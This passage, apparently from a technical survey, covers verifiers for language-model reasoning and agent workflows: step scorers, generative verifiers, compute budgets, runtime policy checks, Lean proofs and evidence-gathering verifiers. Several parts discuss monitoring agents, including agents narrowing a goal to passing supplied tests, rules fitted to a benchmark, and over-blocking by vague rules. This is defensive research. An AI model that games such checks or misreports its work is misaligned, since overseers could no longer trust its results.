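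A measure of eventual success is useful for deciding which partial solution to continue (see the section on search). It is less suitable for a verifier block that must keep wrong figures out of later steps. A block trained to predict eventual success could pass the $110 million because later steps sometimes correct it, even though they might not do so in the actual run.

Even so, the labels were good enough to improve best-of-N selection. The table shows the share of correct answers when each method chose among 256 solutions. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems.

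| Model and problems | Majority vote | Outcome scorer | Math-Shepherd | Math-Shepherd with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 70B, GSM8K | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| LLaMA2 70B, MATH | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 88.2% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% | 48.1% |

The advantage over the outcome scorer was larger on the harder problems, which need more steps. These models are far weaker than those of late 2026, which solve nearly all such problems without help.

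Finishing every partial solution eight times takes a lot of computing. A later section describes how binary search can find the first bad step with fewer completions. Labels can also come from a formal tool. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to label the steps of mathematical proofs, then trains a verifier that reads only the ordinary-language version. These labels come from a mechanical check of the mathematics rather than from whether a model happens to reach the right answer.

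### Combining step scores

To compare whole solutions, a step scorer has to turn many scores into one. The common choices are the product of the scores, the lowest score and the last score. They can disagree, as in this example of two ten-step solutions:

| Step scores | Product | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution X: every step 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Solution Y: third step 0.70, the others 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

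The product and the last score favour Y, while the lowest score favours X. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. But the product penalizes length. Twenty steps at 0.95 have a product of only 0.36, so splitting the same work into smaller steps can lower its score. The lowest score avoids this but ignores how many other steps are doubtful. The last score works only if the scorer takes earlier mistakes into account when scoring the last step.

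The method of combining step scores has made little difference in practice. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the lowest score. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also found only marginal differences between the product, average, lowest and last scores, with the lowest slightly ahead overall.

A workflow with a verifier block around each step needs a score threshold for accepting a step, but it doesn't need to combine scores. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections. The natural choice of 0.5 works only if the scores match real probabilities. Lightman and colleagues found that their large scorer was slightly biased towards positive labels, so when they used it to label data, they counted a step as wrong if the scorer gave the negative label a probability above 20%.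 The developer of a filing workflow could set the threshold by scoring a few hundred extracted figures whose correct values are known.

### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

A step scorer must judge a step in a single pass, however hard the step is. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained language models to reason in writing before judging a solution. Their method, GenRM, gives the verifier a problem and a proposed solution. The verifier works through the solution, then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct.

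The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to those two words at the end of its reasoning. One common version is

P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)].

Because the written reasoning can differ each time, the verifier can check the same solution several times and average the scores. Suppose it checks the $110 million figure three times. In two checks, it detects that the figure comes from last year's column and gives scores of 0.1 and 0.2. In the third, it confirms only that the figure appears on the page and gives 0.9. The average is 0.4, so a block with a threshold of 0.5 would reject the figure, although the third check alone would have passed it. Averaging does not help if the verifier misses the column heading every time.

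In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe how to train such a verifier. A stronger model, GPT-4o in their experiments, reads each proposed solution alongside a reference solution and writes a check ending in a verdict. The researchers keep only the checks whose verdict matches the correctness of the final answer, balance the "Yes" and "No" verdicts, and train the smaller model to write similar checks without seeing the reference.

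This filter tests only a check's verdict, not its reasoning. A check that misses the real mistake and objects to a correct step still passes if it ends in "No". Advani's example of two errors that cancel out shows the opposite problem. A check that correctly rejects the flawed reasoning would fail the filter because the final answer is right.

### ThinkPRM and learning from few labels

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, filtered the checks step by step instead. They used a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to check solutions from PRM800K and give a verdict on each step. They kept a check only if every verdict matched the human label, the check followed the required format and it was not too long. About one in five met the first two conditions. They trained their verifier, ThinkPRM, on a final set of 1,000 checks covering about 8,000 step labels.

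The comparison step scorer was trained on all 712,000 labels in the PRM800K training set, and ThinkPRM used about 1% as many. This reduces the human labelling needed but not the training overall, because ThinkPRM starts from models that had already learned to reason at length, and another reasoning model wrote its examples. ThinkPRM mainly has to apply an existing skill in a consistent format, while a step scorer has to learn to express a judgement as a single number.

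Much of the improvement from training came from making the models' output more consistent. Before training, the models sometimes tried to solve the problem themselves, repeated the same text without stopping, or ended without a usable verdict. Small changes in the wording of the instructions could move their scores by three or four points. For one 14-billion-parameter model, training cut the share of unusable outputs from 13–19% to about 2%. When Khalifa and colleagues trained their smallest verifier, Math-Shepherd-style labels worked about as well as human labels.

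A small verifier trained on 65,000 checks filtered by step labels did better than one trained on 128,000 checks filtered only by the final answer.

#### What ProcessBench measures

The main test of ThinkPRM as a verifier used *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark of 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems from school to olympiad level. People marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that every step was correct. A verifier has to find the first error or report that there is none, so it gets no credit for rejecting a faulty solution if it identifies the wrong step as the first error.

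The standard score, F1, combines accuracy on faulty solutions (a) with accuracy on fully correct ones (b):

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A verifier that finds the first error in 60% of faulty solutions and passes 90% of correct ones scores 72%. One that passes everything scores zero because it finds no errors. Researchers turn step scores into an answer by choosing the first step that scores below a threshold, often 0.5.

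The benchmark also shows why a correct final answer is a poor basis for labeling steps as correct on hard problems. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K and 18.8% on MATH, compared with 32.2% and 51.8% on the two olympiad-level sets.

The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that early step scorers often failed on problems harder than their training data and did worse than general models prompted to critique each step. Label quality still matters. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a scorer trained on automatically generated approximate labels had a very low F1, while the best result came from a scorer trained with large-scale step supervision.

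#### ThinkPRM's results

Khalifa and colleagues used an easier version of the ProcessBench task. They took only the two olympiad-level sets and asked whether each solution contained a mistake, not where it was, so their scores can't be compared directly with standard ProcessBench scores. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 72.8% and 67.8% on the two sets before training, and 87.3% and 85.7% afterwards. ThinkPRM also did better than the step scorer trained from the same model on about 100 times as many labels.

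The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from about 5% to 76%. Random guessing scores between 33% and 39% on these sets, so the initial 5% mostly reflects outputs without a usable verdict, which made up more than half of the total.

Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM only on mathematics, then tested it on best-of-N selection in other subjects. It beat the step scorer by 8% on 86 graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5% on 200 programming problems. These results are encouraging but imprecise, because the differences amount to roughly seven questions and nine problems.

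ThinkPRM has two weaknesses that matter for verifier blocks. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to set a threshold that sends doubtful cases to a person. Once it judges a step wrong, it also becomes more likely to reject later correct steps. A filing workflow could reduce the second problem by checking each extracted figure in a separate call.

### Whether step-level checking helps outside mathematics

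The ThinkPRM experiments compared a generative verifier with a step scorer but did not settle whether judging each step works better than judging the whole solution. Lee and colleagues made both comparisons together by training four verifiers: an outcome scorer, a step scorer, a generative verifier that gives one verdict on the whole solution, and a generative verifier that gives a verdict on each step.

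In mathematics, with human step labels, the results resembled earlier ones. The step scorer beat the outcome scorer, and the generative verifiers beat both. The results were different on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law, health, history and engineering. There, the step scorer did about as well as the outcome scorer, and the step-by-step generative verifier was not competitive. The generative verifier that judged the whole solution was the most reliable, with gains in every field.

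Lee and colleagues give two explanations, the first of which is solution length. When a solution fails whenever one of its steps is rejected, false rejections add up, as they do across VeriMAP's checks. A verifier that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps would reject 18% of fully correct ten-step solutions and 55% of 40-step ones. Long solutions also contain more mistakes that the model later corrects, and a verifier that stops at the first mistake never reaches the correction.

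The second explanation is label quality. Human experts had not labelled the steps in these fields, so Lee and colleagues used labels from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model. When they added artificial errors to the step labels in mathematics, performance fell most for the step scorer and little for the generative verifier that judged whole solutions.

Noisy labels also distorted the training data for the step-by-step generative verifier. The filter keeps a check only if every step verdict matches its label. If each verdict has a 95% chance of matching, 77% of five-step checks pass but only 36% of 20-step ones. The verifier is then trained mostly on short solutions but has to judge long ones in use. In the actual data, 94,156 checks passed the step-level filter, compared with 171,780 for whole solutions.

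The result applies best to a workflow that runs several times and chooses one of the finished outputs. For that choice, a verdict on the whole filing report may work as well as ten separate scores, or better. But a workflow that repairs individual steps needs to locate the mistake, and a low score for the whole report doesn't show whether to repeat the extraction of company A's figure or the unit conversion. Lee and colleagues did not test whether locating mistakes more accurately leads to better repairs.

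### Whether verification is worth its cost

A written check can be longer than the solution it examines, and the same computing could instead produce more solutions for a majority vote. The comparison with voting therefore depends on whether researchers count the computing used for the checks.

Singhi and colleagues measure cost as

C = S(1 + λV),

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32 checks per solution let the generative verifier match majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But its checks could run to twice the length of a solution, so each solution cost 65 units with its checks and one unit without. A quarter as many solutions therefore cost about 16 times as much.

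Other mixtures of solutions and checks are more efficient, but voting still performed better at low budgets in every test. The table shows how much compute the generative verifier needed relative to voting. "Trained" models were trained to verify, while "prompted" models were only given instructions.

| Model and test | Verifier | Computing to match voting | Later gain over voting | Computing for that gain |
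|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | Trained | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | Trained | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | Trained | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | Prompted | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, science questions | Prompted | Not given | 2.5% | 256× |

AIME is a difficult American mathematics competition. The large gain there fits another of the paper's findings, that verification helps most on hard problems, where the correct answer is often in the minority. Several other gains are small in absolute terms. The science test had only 64 questions, so its 2.5% gain is fewer than two questions.

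Better verifiers need less computing. On MATH, the small Llama model reached the same accuracy with up to 16 times less computing when it was trained to verify than when it was only prompted to. QwQ-32B, the only reasoning model in the comparison, also overtook voting at a much lower multiple than most of the other models. The multiples may therefore be lower for late-2026 models.

When the budget C grows, most of the increase should go to new solutions. In these experiments, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to C^0.39. Ten times the budget would therefore go to about 3.7 times as many solutions, with 2.5 times as many checks of each.

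#### Cheap scores combined with votes

Voting and scoring can also work together. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer to rate solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter model. It gives one score to a whole solution, so it is an outcome scorer rather than a step scorer, but it saves compute in the same way, by producing a number without writing text.

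Suppose that ten runs of the filing workflow produce three different totals:

| Reported total | Runs | Average score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,180 million | 5 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| $225 million (correct) | 4 | 0.70 | 2.80 |
| $215 million | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Majority voting picks $45,180 million, because five runs made the same unit error. Best-of-N selection picks $215 million, because one wrong run received an unusually high score. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each total and picks the correct one. Another method starts from the average score and subtracts a penalty for totals with little support,

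α ln N / (n + 1),

where N is the number of runs, n is the number that gave this total, and α is usually 0.5. It also picks $225 million, with a result of 0.47 against 0.37 for $215 million and 0.11 for $45,180 million.

On AIME 2025, with 32 solutions per problem, majority voting was right 66.6% of the time. The scorer alone reached only 60.8%, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that it rates highly. Weighted voting reached 68.8% and the method with a penalty 69.1%.

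Scoring all 32 solutions added 2% to the computing needed to write them. Having Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion parameters, write one check of each solution took about 76 times as much computing as scoring them, and more than writing the solutions did.

Montgomery and colleagues then compared the approaches at equal budgets, measured in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The scorer with voting beat the generative verifier by 6.1% at 5 × 10^15 operations per problem and by 2.5% at 10^16. The generative verifier did better above about 2.2 × 10^16 operations, which is enough for about 34 solutions with scores, or eight or nine solutions with two written checks each. The generative verifier has too few solutions to choose from at smaller budgets. As the budget grows, extra solutions rarely add a new correct answer, and choosing well matters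 more.

The lower-compute method performed better below about 22.5 minutes per problem on a single Nvidia H100 chip. It was ahead by 15.3% at 13.8 minutes and by 2.8% at 15.7 minutes.

Singhi and colleagues and Montgomery and colleagues both found that written checks are worth their compute only when the compute budget is large. Their findings conflict mainly with earlier comparisons that left out the compute used for checking. Both studies used questions with short answers, which a program can compare. For similar outputs, such as the filing workflow's figures, a sensible first use of a small budget is to run the extraction a few more times and score the results with a method that needs little compute. A written check is more useful where the attempts are likely to make the same mistake.

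### Finer scores for long agent runs

Voting is much harder when the output is a repaired program or a changed database. A model judge can compare such results, but it often gives them the same score. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) address this by using the probabilities behind the judge's score, without training a new model.

An ordinary judge picks the most likely score and discards the rest of the distribution. Suppose it rates two runs from 1 to 5. It gives run A a 60% probability of 5 and 40% of 4, and run B a 55% probability of 5, 30% of 4 and 15% of 3. The most likely score is 5 in both cases, so the runs tie. The expected score, which weights each possible score by its probability, is 4.6 for A and 4.4 for B.

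Kwok and colleagues average these expected scores over repeated evaluations and several criteria:

R = (1/CK) × Σ p(v) × φ(v),

where C is the number of criteria, K is the number of repeats, p(v) is the probability of score v, and φ(v) is its numerical value. The sum runs over all scores, repeats and criteria.

They tested the method on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of long tasks that agents carry out through a command line. The verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to give a successful run a higher score than a failed run at the same task. There are three ways to spend more on the verdict or make it finer:

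- **Granularity.** Increasing the number of score levels from one to 20 raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. This gives the verifier no new information about the run, but loses less of its uncertainty to rounding.
- **Repeats.** Averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. The gains shrank as repeats increased, because the verifier made some of the same mistakes each time.
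- **Criteria.** Separate questions asked whether the run met the specification, whether its output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of errors. Each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4%, and together they gave 78.3%.

The ordinary judge tied on 26.7% of comparisons when it ran one evaluation and on 5.5% when it ran 16. Expected scores produced no ties, and a single evaluation using them was about as accurate as 16 from the ordinary judge.

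Removing ties also forces the verifier to choose when it has little basis for doing so. In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. The successful run compared its result with the original query on the original database, while the failed run made the comparison on an altered copy. Over 100 evaluations, the ordinary judge scored the successful run higher 12 times and tied the two runs 88 times. With expected scores on 20 levels, the verifier scored the successful run higher 77 times and the failed run higher 23 times. That is better than breaking the judge's ties at random, which would give about 56 correct choices. But if a workflow can ask a person for help, it might be better to treat a near-tie as "unknown".

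#### The pivot tournament

Comparing every pair of candidates quickly takes a lot of compute, since 20 candidates make 190 pairs. Kwok and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons with a tournament. They first arrange the N candidates in a random ring and compare each one with its two neighbours. Every candidate appears once in the first position of the prompt and once in the second, which offsets any preference the verifier has for one position. The k candidates with the best results become pivots. The verifier then compares every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with one another. The candidate with the best average result wins.

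The number of comparisons is at most

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2.

With 20 candidates and three pivots, the total is 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 comparisons. The actual number can be a little lower because the method skips pairs it has already compared in the ring.

Kwok and colleagues tried this on Terminal-Bench with 20 runs per task. A run picked at random succeeded 52.64% of the time. The table shows the total number of comparisons across the benchmark and the success rate of the chosen runs.

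| Method | Comparisons | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One pivot | 2,570 | 65.83% |
| Three pivots | 4,723 | 66.17% |
| Nine pivots | 9,630 | 67.13% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.42% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand comparisons. Comparing every pair instead of using one pivot takes five times as many comparisons and adds 1.6 percentage points. With the standard settings of eight repeats and three criteria, each comparison takes 24 model calls, so a single task with 74 comparisons would need 1,776 calls.

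#### Results on agent tasks

In the main Terminal-Bench experiment, GPT-5.5 attempted each task five times and Gemini 2.5 Flash helped choose the run to submit. The success rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%, so the method achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the method chose among three runs, each from a different model. Its success rate was 78.2%, compared with 76.8% for the best single model and 84.4% for a perfect verifier.

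The verifier in these tests was an older and cheaper model than those doing most of the work, which supports the idea that judging work can be easier than producing it. But unlike Singhi, Montgomery and colleagues, Kwok and colleagues do not compare the method with using the same amount of computing on a stronger agent.

They also tested it on individual steps, which is closer to how a verifier block is used. At each step, the agent proposed several actions and the verifier chose one. With nine proposals instead of one, success rose from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench with Gemini 3 Flash, and from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, another agent benchmark, with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Choosing between actions before carrying one out can prevent damage that a retry could not undo, such as a deleted file.

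The method needs the probabilities of the score tokens, which some providers of leading models do not release. Kwok and colleagues work around this by having the closed model write the reasoning and an open model turn it into a score. This recovers most of the gain, but the score still depends on reading a record of the run. Agent-as-a-Verifier, covered in the next section, criticizes this reliance on scores and has the verifier gather its own evidence.

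## Checks that run code, proofs or tests

These checks include rules written in code, software tests and formal proofs. For example, a program can add three figures and compare the sum with a reported total, and how convincing the report sounds does not affect the result. Such checks are rarely wrong about the condition they test, but that condition may be much narrower than what the user wants.

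### Soundness, completeness and coverage

A specification states in writing the requirements an output must meet. A check is sound with respect to a specification if every output it passes meets those requirements; an unsound check makes false acceptances. A check is complete if it passes every output that meets the requirements; an incomplete check makes false rejections.

Suppose the specification for the filing workflow is that the reported total must equal the sum of the three extracted figures. One line of code can check this soundly and completely. If the model takes company A's $110 million from last year's column, as in the earlier example, it reports a total of $215 million instead of $225 million. This wrong total passes the check because the three extracted figures do add up to $215 million.

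This check covers only the addition in step 8. If it catches every error there and the workflow redoes the sum until it is right, the ten-step job succeeds 63% of the time (0.95 to the ninth power), up from 60%. The verifier blocks described earlier miss a fifth of errors, but they check every step and raise the success rate to 89%.

Additional rules can catch more errors. A rule that the column heading must show the requested year would catch the $110 million, if the workflow records the heading. A rule that the total must be within a factor of three of last year's would catch the unit error that produced $45,180 million. But it would also reject a correct total after a very large merger, and it would still accept $215 million.

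### How interwhen checks a run in progress

The rule about the column heading needs a fact from the middle of the run. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, describe a system that collects such facts while the model is still working. Each of its rules returns true, false or unknown, where "unknown" means that the trace does not yet contain enough information. A run breaks the policy if any rule returns false at any point. The system works as follows:

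1. **Choose a moment to check.** The software watches the trace for markers such as a tool call or a blank line. In the logic puzzles, it checks after every 40 blank lines.
2. **Extract the state.** The software makes a copy of the run so far, called a fork, and asks the copy for the facts that the rules need. The original run never sees this request. When the agent calls a tool, ordinary code reads the tool's name and inputs directly.
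3. **Apply the rules.** The original run continues in the meantime, so a run that breaks no rules loses almost no time.
4. **Roll back if necessary.** If a rule returns false, the system discards everything the model wrote after the fork, adds feedback and resumes from there. After five corrections it gives up and returns "No solution".

In the filing workflow, the model might read $110 million for company A and start looking for company B's figure. The fork reports that the $110 million came from the 2024 column, although the task requires the 2025 figure. The system discards the work on company B and returns the model to company A's table with an explanation.

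Rolling back the text cannot undo a payment or restore a deleted record, so the system holds any tool call that changes outside data until the check has finished. Sherlock, covered in the section on choosing which steps to verify, also lets the workflow continue before the verifier finishes.

An "unknown" result never stops the run, so if the fork fails to report the column heading, the rule can't be tested and the run continues with the wrong figure. Bhat and colleagues found few such failures. Of about 12,000 states extracted from maze puzzles, five were wrong and 15 were missing. They found no errors in 14,587 tool calls or in 398 values that a small model took from users' messages. A badly laid-out financial table would probably be harder to read than any of these.

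### From a policy document to a proved rule

Few tasks come with ready-made verifiers, but many organizations have written policies. Bhat and colleagues gave a strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, a policy and a list of the agent's tools. The model wrote code for each rule and listed when each rule applies. For a telecom company's customer-service policy with 20 rules, writing these cost about $2, and the same code worked with several different agents.

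In a stricter version, the model writes the rules in the proof checker Lean. For example, one rule for an online shop requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. The model writes a formal definition of a valid refund, a function that tests a refund, and a proof that the function returns true exactly when the definition holds. The system uses the function only if Lean accepts the proof. The proof covers every possible input, including those a tester might not think to try.

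The proof does not show that the definition matches the policy. If the definition left out gift cards, Lean could still accept a proof, and the check would block legitimate refunds. So a person has to compare each sentence of the policy with its formal definition, but does not have to read the code or the proof. Bhat and colleagues made this comparison for all 20 telecom rules and found no mismatches.

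Checking that a formal policy matches the written one is hard to automate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that the two should agree in every situation the system could reach, but that nobody can check this directly because ordinary language is ambiguous. *LEANGUARD* (2026), another system that uses Lean to check tool calls, limits its guarantees to the formal specification and trusted inputs. Automation can still help the formal rules cover more of the written policy. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl and Maisel (2026) had a language model draft and criticize rules for a medical agent, and the resulting rules covered substantially more than earlier hand-coded ones.

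### What the rules added

Bhat and colleagues tested the telecom rules on 114 tasks from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In the main test, the agent was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and received the customer's information at the start.

| Rules in use | Tasks completed | Tokens used, relative to no rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 100% |
| Rules from the policy | 42% | 117% |
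| Also rules learned from traces | 71% | 97% |
| Also checks derived from the request | 88% | 97% |

The largest gain came from adding rules that were missing from the policy. To find them, the researchers ran the agent on ten training tasks and examined why it failed. For example, the policy let an agent add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, while the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. A rule requiring exactly 2 GB raises the score, but it would be a mistake for a company that meant "at most". Part of the improvement therefore comes from matching the benchmark's requirements rather than from following the written policy better.

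A policy describes what an agent may do, but not everything a particular customer needs, so some checks are derived from the customer's request. A small model reads the request and lists the necessary actions, and before the conversation ends, the system checks that the agent has done them. Used without the other rules, these checks raised the success rate only to 39%.

The agent used about as many tokens as in an unchecked run, probably because the feedback cut short unproductive reasoning. It completed 84% of tasks with rules proved in Lean and 88% with Python rules that a person had validated. The proofs reduced the amount of code to review but did not improve the agent's work.

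The telecom rules also helped stronger agents, raising success from 47% to 84% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 72% to 95% for GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 improved only from 55.0% to 57.7% on a harder travel-booking benchmark with its own rules.

Vague policies led to over-blocking. AgentSafetyBench, a test of whether agents avoid unsafe actions, warns against "calling tools before obtaining the necessary information" but doesn't define what is necessary. With rules from both the policy and the request, the safety score rose from 49% to 72%. The helpfulness score on tasks the agent could complete safely fell from 98% to 89%, and token use rose by 32%.

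#### Checking the process or only the answer

Bhat and colleagues also compared checking during the run with checking only the final answer, using the same verifiers and up to four attempts. On maze puzzles, checking during the run scored 97.9%, compared with 88.8% for checking only the answer. The answer to a maze puzzle is a single multiple-choice letter, which gives a verifier very little to test. The answer-only method used no more tokens than an unchecked run, which suggests it almost never rejected an answer.

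The two methods did equally well when the answer contained everything the verifier needed. In one puzzle, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and code can fully check the final expression. Both methods solved 99.5% of these puzzles, but checking during the run used 69% of the tokens of an unchecked run, while checking only the answer used 106%. A revenue total is more like the maze answer, because "$215 million" does not show which column the figures came from.

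### When an interruption can do harm

A false alarm interrupts a run that was going well, and the feedback may persuade the model to abandon a correct answer. Bhat and colleagues analyse this with a two-state model like the one used earlier for the filing job. At each step, a compliant run breaks a rule with probability q, and a non-compliant run recovers by itself with probability r. Let c be the verifier's catch rate and f its false-alarm rate. Let h be the chance that feedback repairs a real violation, and g the chance that a run stays compliant after a false alarm. With the verifier, the probabilities for each step become:

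- Staying compliant: (1 − f)(1 − q) + fg
- Recovering: ch + (1 − c)r

Their finite-horizon theorem says that, for a run of any length, checking never lowers the chance of ending in a compliant state if these conditions hold:

- A compliant run is at least as likely to stay compliant as a non-compliant run is to recover by itself.
- Feedback on a real violation repairs it at least as often as the model would have without help.
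- Either the verifier raises no false alarms, or a false alarm makes the run no more likely to go wrong.

The condition about false alarms matters most in practice, because a false alarm can make a run worse, while a missed violation leaves it as it would have been without the verifier.

Suppose q is 5%, r is zero, c is 80%, h is 90% and f is 10%. If false alarms do no extra harm (g = 95%), the run is compliant after ten steps about 94% of the time, compared with 60% without checks. If half of all false alarms derail the run (g = 50%), the theorem no longer applies. The checked run is then less likely than the unchecked run to be compliant after one step (90.5% against 95%) and after two. From the third step on it is more likely to be compliant, with an 88% chance after ten steps, because only the checked run can recover from violations.

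Bhat and colleagues measured these quantities for two telecom rules whose outcome they could read from the logs. The verifier caught every violation and raised no false alarms, and compliance rose from 62% to 100%. The over-blocking on AgentSafetyBench shows that vaguer rules can be less reliable. Where false alarms are likely, they recommend milder feedback, such as "consider this suggestion if appropriate".

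### Formal proofs of reasoning steps

The telecom rules test a few fields in a tool call, but to check a mathematical argument, a system first has to translate its sentences into Lean. In *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the SAFE system described earlier, a model translates each step separately. Some steps, such as summaries, need no proof. Others receive the result "failed formalization", often because ideas from geometry and combinatorics are hard to express in Lean. Lean cannot check these steps.

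Requiring a complete formal proof can leave almost none of a model's reasoning checked. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), a model had to write a full Lean proof after its ordinary reasoning. On one set of logic problems 13.8% of attempts passed, and on another 4.4% did. Most of the successful proofs consisted of one automatic command that had little to do with the model's reasoning.

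Translation also causes false rejections. *LeanSide* (2026) uses Lean to check proofs that people write in ordinary language. Experts judged 56 of the 137 proofs in its user studies to be fully correct. The system rarely passed a bad proof, but it marked 11 of those 56 as wrong and four as incomplete, a false-rejection rate of 27%.

A mistranslation can also make Lean prove the wrong statement. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) guards against this by recording a theorem as verified only after its human authors confirm that the Lean version matches the claim in their paper.

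*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) explains that every command Lean accepts is a valid step, even if the proof is unfinished. A workflow can therefore keep the accepted steps of a failed proof and repair the rest.

### Checking forwards and backwards

Even when every step follows from the one before, the answer may not satisfy the original problem. For example, squaring both sides of √x = x − 2 gives x² − 5x + 4 = 0, whose solutions are 1 and 4. The algebra is correct, but 1 does not solve the original equation, because √1 is 1 and 1 − 2 is −1.

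*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses two checking agents. The forward agent starts from the problem and checks whether each step justifies the next. The backward agent starts from the answer and checks whether it meets all the conditions in the problem. Each agent plans its checks, carries them out one by one, and gives a verdict. Both can run short Python programs to test calculations.

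In the filing workflow, the forward agent would confirm that 110, 45 and 60 add up to 215. The backward agent would start from the claim that $215 million is the combined revenue for 2025 and check whether each figure belongs to that year.

To choose among several solutions, the system averages the two agents' confidence scores. It sends a solution back for revision unless both agents approve it. The researchers trained one 4-billion-parameter model to play both roles, first on examples of successful checks and then by rewarding correct verdicts.

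In the test, the trained system chose among 128 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. It picked a correct solution 77.4% of the time without Python and 79.0% with it, compared with 72.4% for the original 4-billion-parameter model acting as an ordinary judge. Most of the gain therefore came from training and the structured checks rather than from running code. An older 7-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, so the test provides little evidence about how well the system handles errors by late-2026 models.

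The two-way check used 8,349 tokens on average, compared with 2,560 for the ordinary judge, and took nearly three times as long. Checking in only one direction halves the compute but is somewhat less accurate.

### Gathering evidence from the finished work

AgentV-RL reads a solution and checks its calculations. An agent that repairs a program or edits a database leaves both a written record and files that a verifier can inspect and run. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the verifier bases its verdict on tests of the finished work instead of scoring the record.

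A model first builds a claim graph, which lists the claims that the agent's work relies on and links each claim to the ones that support it. Claims about past actions point to the matching entries in the record, so the agent's own summary does not count as evidence. The last claim is that the finished work meets the task's requirements.

A separate model call then writes the task contract, a list of conditions that the finished work must meet. This call receives the task and basic information about the starting files, but not the agent's answer, record or finished files. This prevents the agent's account from narrowing the goal, for example from "the program works" to "the program passes the supplied tests".

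A critic tries to describe a result that meets every condition in the contract but fails the task, which would make the check unsound. It also tries to describe one that completes the task but breaks a condition, which would make the check incomplete. Other model calls then choose a test for each condition, run it in a copy of the environment as the agent left it, and review the evidence.

Ordinary code combines the results into one of five verdicts:

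- **Verified:** every condition holds, with conclusive evidence.
- **Supported:** every condition holds, but some of the evidence is limited.
- **Partial:** every completed check passed, but some checks could not run in the environment.
- **Unverified:** a check failed to finish, or all the evidence comes from the agent's own record.
- **Refuted:** conclusive evidence shows that the work breaks a required condition.

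A wrong claim in the middle of the graph does not prove the final result wrong, because an agent can reach a correct result through faulty steps.

#### Results on agent tasks

Sun and colleagues tested Agent-as-a-Verifier on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using five recorded runs of each of 89 command-line tasks. The choice of run mattered in 36 tasks, where some runs had passed the benchmark's tests and others had failed. Agent-as-a-Verifier ranked a passing run first in 30 of these tasks. LLM-as-a-Verifier, the scoring method described earlier, did so in 24 with the same underlying model.

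That comparison probably makes the new system look better than it is. The scoring method could not use token probabilities because the model does not provide them. With a different model that does, the scoring method's published result corresponds to about 28 of the 36 pools. Sun and colleagues also count a tie for first place between a passing run and a failing one as a success, although a real workflow would have to choose between them.

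An agent could then consult the verifier while working, receive counterexamples to its claims, and correct its work before finishing. The table shows how many tasks the agent solved.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent alone | Agent with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public problems | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws | 50 | 37 | 45 |

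On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for ordinary numerical calculation to detect. The verifier refuted that answer with a mathematical argument, and the agent corrected it.

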